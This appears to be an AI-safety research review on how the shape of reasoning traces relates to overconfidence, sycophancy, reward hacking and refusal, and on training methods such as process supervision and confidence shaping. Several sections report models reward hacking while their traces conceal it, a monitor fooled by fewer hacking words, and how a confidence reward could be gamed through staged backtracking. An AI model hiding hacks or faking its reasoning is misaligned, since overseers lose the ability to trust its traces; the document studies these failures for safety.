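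If *a* is the share of continuations that choose the suggested answer, the effect of shape on sycophancy is

(*a*, side by side − *a*, back and forth) with the suggestion − (*a*, side by side − *a*, back and forth) without it.

Suppose that when a wrong answer is suggested, the share of wrong answers is 40 per cent with the side-by-side arrangement and 52 per cent with the other. Without the suggestion, the shares are 20 and 24 per cent. The effect is −12 − (−4) = −8 percentage points. The side-by-side arrangement reduces wrong answers by 4 points even without a suggestion, so only the remaining 8 of the 12 points count as a reduction in sycophancy. If the effect varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, 200 questions would give a standard error of 1.4 points, enough to detect an effect of about 4 points.

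This would not fully separate shape from content, because setting an argument aside implies that it failed. Using both orders would balance that implication between the two answers. A third version could test early commitment by naming a favourite answer before presenting the same arguments. For reward hacking, a loophole would replace the user's suggestion. For refusal, the two arguments would support a harmless and a harmful reading of the request. For overconfidence, the model would state its confidence after answering.

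### The premises applied to each failure

| Failure | Shape varies on the same prompt | Text affects the outcome | Shape alone changes the failure | Holds across models and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Yes | Yes | Some support | Unclear |
| Sycophancy | Probably | Yes, to varying degrees | Not isolated | Unclear |
| Reward hacking | Probably | Depends on the loophole | Untested | Doubtful |
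| Refusal | Yes, but the outcome often doesn't | On a minority of prompts | Untested | Doubtful |

The causal argument is strongest for overconfidence. Calibration got worse when Yoon and colleagues removed alternatives and backtracking, but their edit changed more than the shape of the trace, so it only partly supports the third premise. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest a rival account in which low internal confidence causes both the backtracking and the low stated confidence. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yoon and colleagues changed stated confidence by editing finished text. Low internal confidence may lead a model to backtrack, and the resulting text may then help keep its stated confidence low. The fourth premise is weaker, since the editing experiment used one model and longer reasoning has had mixed effects on calibration.

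There is good evidence that the reasoning text affects sycophancy. Duszenko's resampling shows that the same prompt can lead to a sycophantic answer or a non-sycophantic one, though it doesn't compare the shapes of the traces. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 7B never changed its answer after a challenge when it had to reply without reasoning, but it abandoned 19.7 per cent of its right answers when it could write at length.

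A trace can also support one answer while the model gives another. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged models eight times in a row without giving them new evidence. In one case, after a single "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B's trace again concludes that option C is right, but the model then answers D. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the trace still supported the right answer in 50.7 per cent of the cases where Qwen3-32B first abandoned that answer. With its reasoning mode off, the written response still supported the right answer in only 12.8 per cent of such cases.

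Li, Krishnan and Padman infer that reasoning creates this gap, but the overall rates suggest a more favourable interpretation. Qwen3-32B gave way on 30.1 per cent of questions without reasoning and 12.0 per cent with it. Reasoning prevented most of the failures in which the text did not support the right answer, which fell from about 26 to 6 per cent of questions. Failures in which the text did support it rose only from about 4 to 6 per cent. A better search would do little to prevent these, because the trace had already found the right answer.

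No experiment has isolated the effect of search shape on sycophancy. Bhalla and Gligorić's five-step comparison and Lee's longer replies both changed more than the arrangement of the reasoning. Extra reasoning has also had mixed effects across models.

For reward hacking, whether the second premise holds depends on the loophole. Changing the trace may make no difference if the model can copy a leaked answer, but it should matter if the model has to work to find the exploit. The fourth premise is doubtful because a wider search could make immediate shortcuts rarer and last-resort hacks more common.

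Search shape has the least room to affect refusal, because on most prompts the outcome hardly varies between traces. Where it does vary, the text of the trace matters. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that the trace reinforced refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. However, the defences that Ri and colleagues tested changed refusal rates without making the models deliberate more. No one has yet tested whether more deliberation would itself change refusals, and the differences between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 give little reason to expect the same result in every model.

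## Training models to search differently

Developers can try to change how a model searches before anyone has settled why search shape matters. Ordinary reinforcement learning with an outcome reward already changes it, sometimes for the worse. When Gai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic puzzles, some intermediate versions of the model stopped reasoning and wrote only the final equation. When told to write out its thinking, one of these versions solved 59 of 100 puzzles, and a monitor found 169 flaws in its traces. A version that had kept reasoning throughout training solved 98, with 2 flaws. A reward that also covers the reasoning might prevent this, but it gives the model something new to exploit.

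### One flawed trace, scored twice

This invented trace answers the question about the train's average speed. It reaches the right answer, 40 km/h, by a method that doesn't work.

| Step | Outcome reward | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| "The average of 30 and 60 is 45." | – | Sound |
| "The train spends longer at 30 km/h, so the answer is below 45." | – | Sound |
| "The speeds differ by 30, and a sixth of that is 5, so the answer is 5 lower." | – | Unsound |
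| "45 − 5 = 40, so the answer is 40 km/h." | Correct | Rests on the unsound step |

Nothing in the question justifies taking a sixth of the difference. For speeds of 20 and 60 km/h, the same method gives 33.3 instead of the correct 30. An outcome reward depends only on the last line, so it reinforces the invented rule along with the rest of the trace. Process supervision gives the third step a low score, so training can discourage the rule while still reinforcing the first two steps.

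Uesato and colleagues (2022) described feedback on each step and feedback on the final answer as fundamentally different, according to *TextualVerifier* (2025). *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two directly by training reward models, which score solutions, on identical sets of up to 200 solutions per mathematics problem and varying only the supervision. One group of reward models learned from a large scoring model's score for every step, another from the same model's single verdict on each solution, and a third from a check of the final answer.

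Step-by-step scores worked best at every amount of data. The single verdict also beat the answer check, so part of step-by-step scoring's advantage over the answer check came from better verdicts rather than extra detail. An answer check accepts solutions like the flawed one about the train, though Lightman and colleagues note that their math problems may exaggerate this weakness. The experiment tested only the scorers, not models trained to earn high scores from them.

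### When a later step repairs an earlier one

Reasoning models make step scores harder to define, because they often write a wrong step and then correct it. Human labels for each step are also expensive, so researchers try to infer step scores from final answers alone. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to do this.

- Uniform assignment gives every step an equal share of the credit.
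- Causal assignment generates continuations from each step and scores the step by how many reach the right answer.
- Weakest-link assignment, which they propose, treats a trace as correct only if every step is correct.

Under the third rule, let *y*ₜ be 1 if the first *t* steps contain an error and 0 otherwise. Then *y*ₜ₊₁ ≥ *y*ₜ, so *y*ₜ stays at 1 after the first error.

In the invented figures for the backtracking trace about the train, 8 of 20 continuations reached 40 after the simple average, and 19 of 20 did after "Wait". Causal assignment would score these steps 0.40 and 0.95, which rewards the repair. Jia and colleagues object that such a score depends on what follows a step, not on whether the step is right, so a false step that the model usually repairs would score well. Their own rule has the opposite problem, because it would count the trace as wrong to the end even though the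 model corrected itself. They leave self-correction out of their main analysis but say in a footnote that a simple transformation extends the method to it.

They also label each training trace by its final answer. Under the weakest-link rule, a right answer then implies that every step was sound, which isn't true of the trace that subtracts a sixth of the difference.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same problem. It trains a model to judge solutions and rewards it only for correctly predicting whether the final answer is right. A model that checks the steps accurately should make better predictions, so step-checking should improve without step labels. This assumes that the validity of the steps determines whether the answer is right. A judge that spotted the invented rule and predicted that the answer was wrong would get no reward, because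 the answer was right.

### Habits that reinforcement learning can build on

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, they can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but by the end Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

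Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the traces: backtracking, checking intermediate results, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write examples of the habits, trained Llama on them, and repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

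In one control experiment, training on examples with empty traces, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at 30 to 35 per cent, so longer text alone didn't help. In another, examples that contained the habits but ended in wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones. Llama therefore seems to have learned from the shape of the search rather than the answers. This comes closer to isolating the effect of search shape than most experiments that edit traces, though it measures success at puzzles rather than safety.

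Every set of examples that taught habits included backtracking, alone or with others, so the experiment can't show whether another habit would have worked without it. Countdown, like the Game of 24, also favours search. In a further experiment, Llama caught up with Qwen after extra training on mathematical web pages filtered to emphasise the habits. The examples therefore don't have to come from Countdown, although the test still used that game.

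When the examples included all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and checking more common and the other two less common. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one candidate after another without comment. A monitor that counted such remarks would have recorded less checking, even though the model was still rejecting candidates until it found one that worked.

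### Rewarding a gradual rise in confidence

Gai and colleagues try to discourage early commitment directly. Their method, progressive confidence shaping, adds steps to GRPO for each attempt at a problem.

1. Cut the trace at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of its length.
2. Force ten answers at each cut and record the share that match the correct answer. The six shares form the confidence trajectory.
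3. Calculate the trajectory's premature-confidence score and multiply it by a coefficient *η* to get the penalty *P*.
4. Subtract the penalty from the attempt's ordinary advantage: *Ã* = *A* − *P*.

Suppose two correct answers each have an advantage of 1.7 and *η* is 0.1. A trace that is nearly certain from the start might have a score of −0.09, which gives an adjusted advantage of 1.709. A gradual trace with a score of −0.68 gets 1.768. The "penalty" is negative in both cases, so it acts as a bonus, and the bonus is larger for the gradual trace.

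The table compares models trained with and without the extra term. It shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, except in the last row, where a problem counts as solved if any of 64 attempts is right.

| Model and task | Outcome reward only | With confidence shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, easier Countdown | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harder Countdown | 19.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science questions | 68.5 | 72.6 |
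| Qwen3-4B, science questions | 73.9 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 71.7 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hard mathematics | 32.2 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 43.3 |

Shaping improved every result, but most of the gains were modest. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain in the last row is from 11 correct answers to 13. The 8-billion-parameter model gained most on the science questions, but after ordinary training it had scored below the 4-billion-parameter one, so part of its gain was recovery from a low starting score.

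The gain on harder Countdown is much larger and needs more caution. The ordinary model's accuracy is about 30 per cent in an appendix instead of 19.1, which would reduce the gain from 42 points to about 31. The ordinary model also solved only 24.0 per cent of the puzzles with 128 attempts at each, compared with 81.2 per cent for the shaped model. The ordinary model had apparently almost stopped varying its attempts, and much of the gain may come from avoiding this. Repeating both kinds of training several times would show how often this loss of variety happens.

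The adjustment was also very small. Gai and colleagues set *η* to 0.01 on the harder puzzles, so the penalty could never change an advantage by more than 0.009. The adjustment would matter most when all eight attempts at a puzzle fail, because the ordinary advantages are then zero and the only signal comes from forced answers that were right partway through a trace. To remove this partial credit, the researchers applied the adjustment only to traces that ended in the right answer, and accuracy still rose by 24.0 points. This supports their view that discouraging early commitment helps, though the gain is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment.

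The reasoning also became sounder. Among traces with correct answers on the harder puzzles, the share with at least one flaw fell from 23.5 to 9.2 per cent. The fall across all traces, from 93.5 to 45.5 per cent, is weaker evidence of this because the monitor automatically counts a wrong final equation as a flaw.

In a safety experiment, Gai and colleagues added misleading hints to mathematics problems, such as a wrong answer attributed to an authority, and searched the traces for phrases that acknowledged them. On AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B mentioned the hint in 22.2 per cent of traces after shaping, compared with 15.2 per cent after ordinary training. On GSM-Hard, the figures were 8.2 and 5.4 per cent. Most traces still didn't mention the hint, but the model may not have followed it in some of these, because the test counts mentions whether or not the model follows the hint. For the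 same reason, the test measures how open the model is about hints, not how sycophantic it is.

### Penalties on the text of a trace

If training rewards the appearance of good reasoning, a model may learn the appearance without the reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a version of this problem at Google, where during one training run a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

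Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A monitor that searched the traces for hacking terms would have suggested that hacking was declining.

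The fall in hacking terms probably overstates the rise in unmentioned hacks. If the number of hacks rose in line with the solution features, from 100 to 126, unmentioned hacks would have increased from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In that case, the model often still disclosed its hacks but used fewer or milder words.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts. This supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

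A trace can become misleading even without a penalty on particular words. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original version. With this penalty, the model learned to hack while its reasoning described actually solving the problem, possibly because the original model usually wrote about honest work, so such text incurred little penalty even when the solution was a hack.

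Process supervision carries a similar risk when a learned model scores the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on such scores can exploit the scorer's quirks without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore replaces the learned scorer with programmed checks of each step's input and output types. These checks are harder to exploit, but they can miss wrong steps whose types are correct. For example, they would reject a step that returned a distance instead of a speed but accept the invented rule about the train, because it takes speeds and returns a speed.

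### Whether a confidence reward can be gamed

Progressive confidence shaping does not reward particular words, so a model can't improve its score by writing "Wait" unless the word changes the answers it gives when its reasoning is cut off. This makes the method harder to game than a count of backtracks, but a model could still exploit the weights in the premature-confidence score. Lower scores are better in this table.

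| Trace | Share of right answers at the six cuts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Steady rise | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | −0.70 |
| Sudden switch halfway | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong throughout | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The best possible score comes from a sudden switch halfway through the trace rather than a gradual rise. On the train question, a model that knew the answer was 40 could earn that score by arguing for 45 in the first half and then switching to 40. This backtracking would be performative, and it could mislead a human reader and distort the results of forced answering.

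Researchers could look for this by training a probe on the model's activations. If the probe predicted 40 from the start while the forced answers remained at 45 until halfway, shaping would have changed the text but not when the model settled on its answer.

A different reward could remove a model's incentive to stage a detour, in which it argues itself into a wrong answer and then corrects it. Gai and colleagues describe a method by Qu and colleagues that splits a trace at words such as "Wait" and rewards a block of reasoning for how much it improves the model's accuracy when it has to answer immediately. If every block counted, the rewards would add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so the model would lose as much reward by arguing itself into the wrong answer as it gained by correcting it.

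The choice of reference answer matters more for safety. The shares measure agreement with the correct answer, so a model that immediately adopts a user's wrong suggestion and never abandons it scores 0, the same as a model that is right from the start. The outcome reward still counts against the wrong answer, but the shaping term doesn't discourage the model from sycophantically committing to it early.

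Shaping would do more against a model that copies a leaked answer, because the model's forced answers would be right from the start and it would not earn the bonus for a gradual rise. But shaping could also encourage the model to delay using the leak, and TRACE misses such late hacks.

In training, Gai and colleagues chose the correct answer as the reference instead of the model's own final answer, which they had used when analysing existing traces. They did so partly because it is hard to tell automatically whether two open-ended answers are equivalent. Their version therefore needs an answer key, which contested questions and many decisions to refuse don't have.

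### Rewarding the use of evidence

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, considered rewarding backtracking and expressions of uncertainty but decided against it, because a model could easily produce artificial self-corrections and excessive hedging. They reward the use of evidence instead:

*R* = (*r*cor + *r*cov + *r*dir) / 3.

The first term, *r*cor, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second is the share of details in the question that the trace explicitly connects to its chosen explanation. The third is 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it starts from an assumed explanation and works back to the evidence, and 0.5 if it mixes the two. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scores the second and third terms.

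In one example, Brad gazes into a fountain and later walks away whistling. The question is whether he made a wish on a shooting star or with a penny. A model trained only for correctness relies on the assumption that he saw a star reflected in the water. The model trained with CEDAR-GRPO uses the fact that people often throw coins into fountains, and chooses the penny.

Salimi and colleagues trained four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 new tasks, including medical diagnosis and finding bugs in software. With CEDAR-GRPO, accuracy was on average 7.4 points higher than before training and 2.7 points higher than with a reward for correctness alone. The largest gain was 30.8 points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on murder mysteries, where accuracy rose from 26.4 to 57.2 per cent. Rewarding correctness alone produced almost all of that gain, raising accuracy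 to 56.4 per cent.

The same model's traces changed too. The table gives average counts per trace, as judged by Gemini 3 Flash.

| Behaviour | Before training | Correctness reward only | CEDAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Exploring several distinct explanations | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Ruling out an alternative with a reason | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.37 |

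None of these behaviours earned a reward, so a model can apparently learn to consider more alternatives when training rewards attention to the evidence. However, the counts are not adjusted for trace length, and a longer trace has more room for all four behaviours. Salimi and colleagues also say that human evaluation would strengthen their conclusions about reasoning quality.

The reward gives 0.67 to a wrong answer with full marks for its use of evidence, but only 0.33 to a right answer with no marks for it. A model could therefore score well by connecting every detail to the wrong explanation, much as a sycophantic model searches for a reading of the question that makes the user right. The gains in accuracy suggest that this was not a serious problem on the 11 tasks, but none of them tests sycophancy, reward hacking or refusal.

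The third term might discourage a useful defence against sycophancy. To test a user's claim that the train averages 45 km/h, a model can assume that the claim is true and check whether the journey time fits. The judge's instructions describe assuming an explanation and then comparing it with the observations as "a core logical flaw". The trained model still ruled out more alternatives with reasons, so the instruction may do little harm in practice. Testing the trained models on questions with misleading suggestions would show whether they became better or worse at checking those suggestions.
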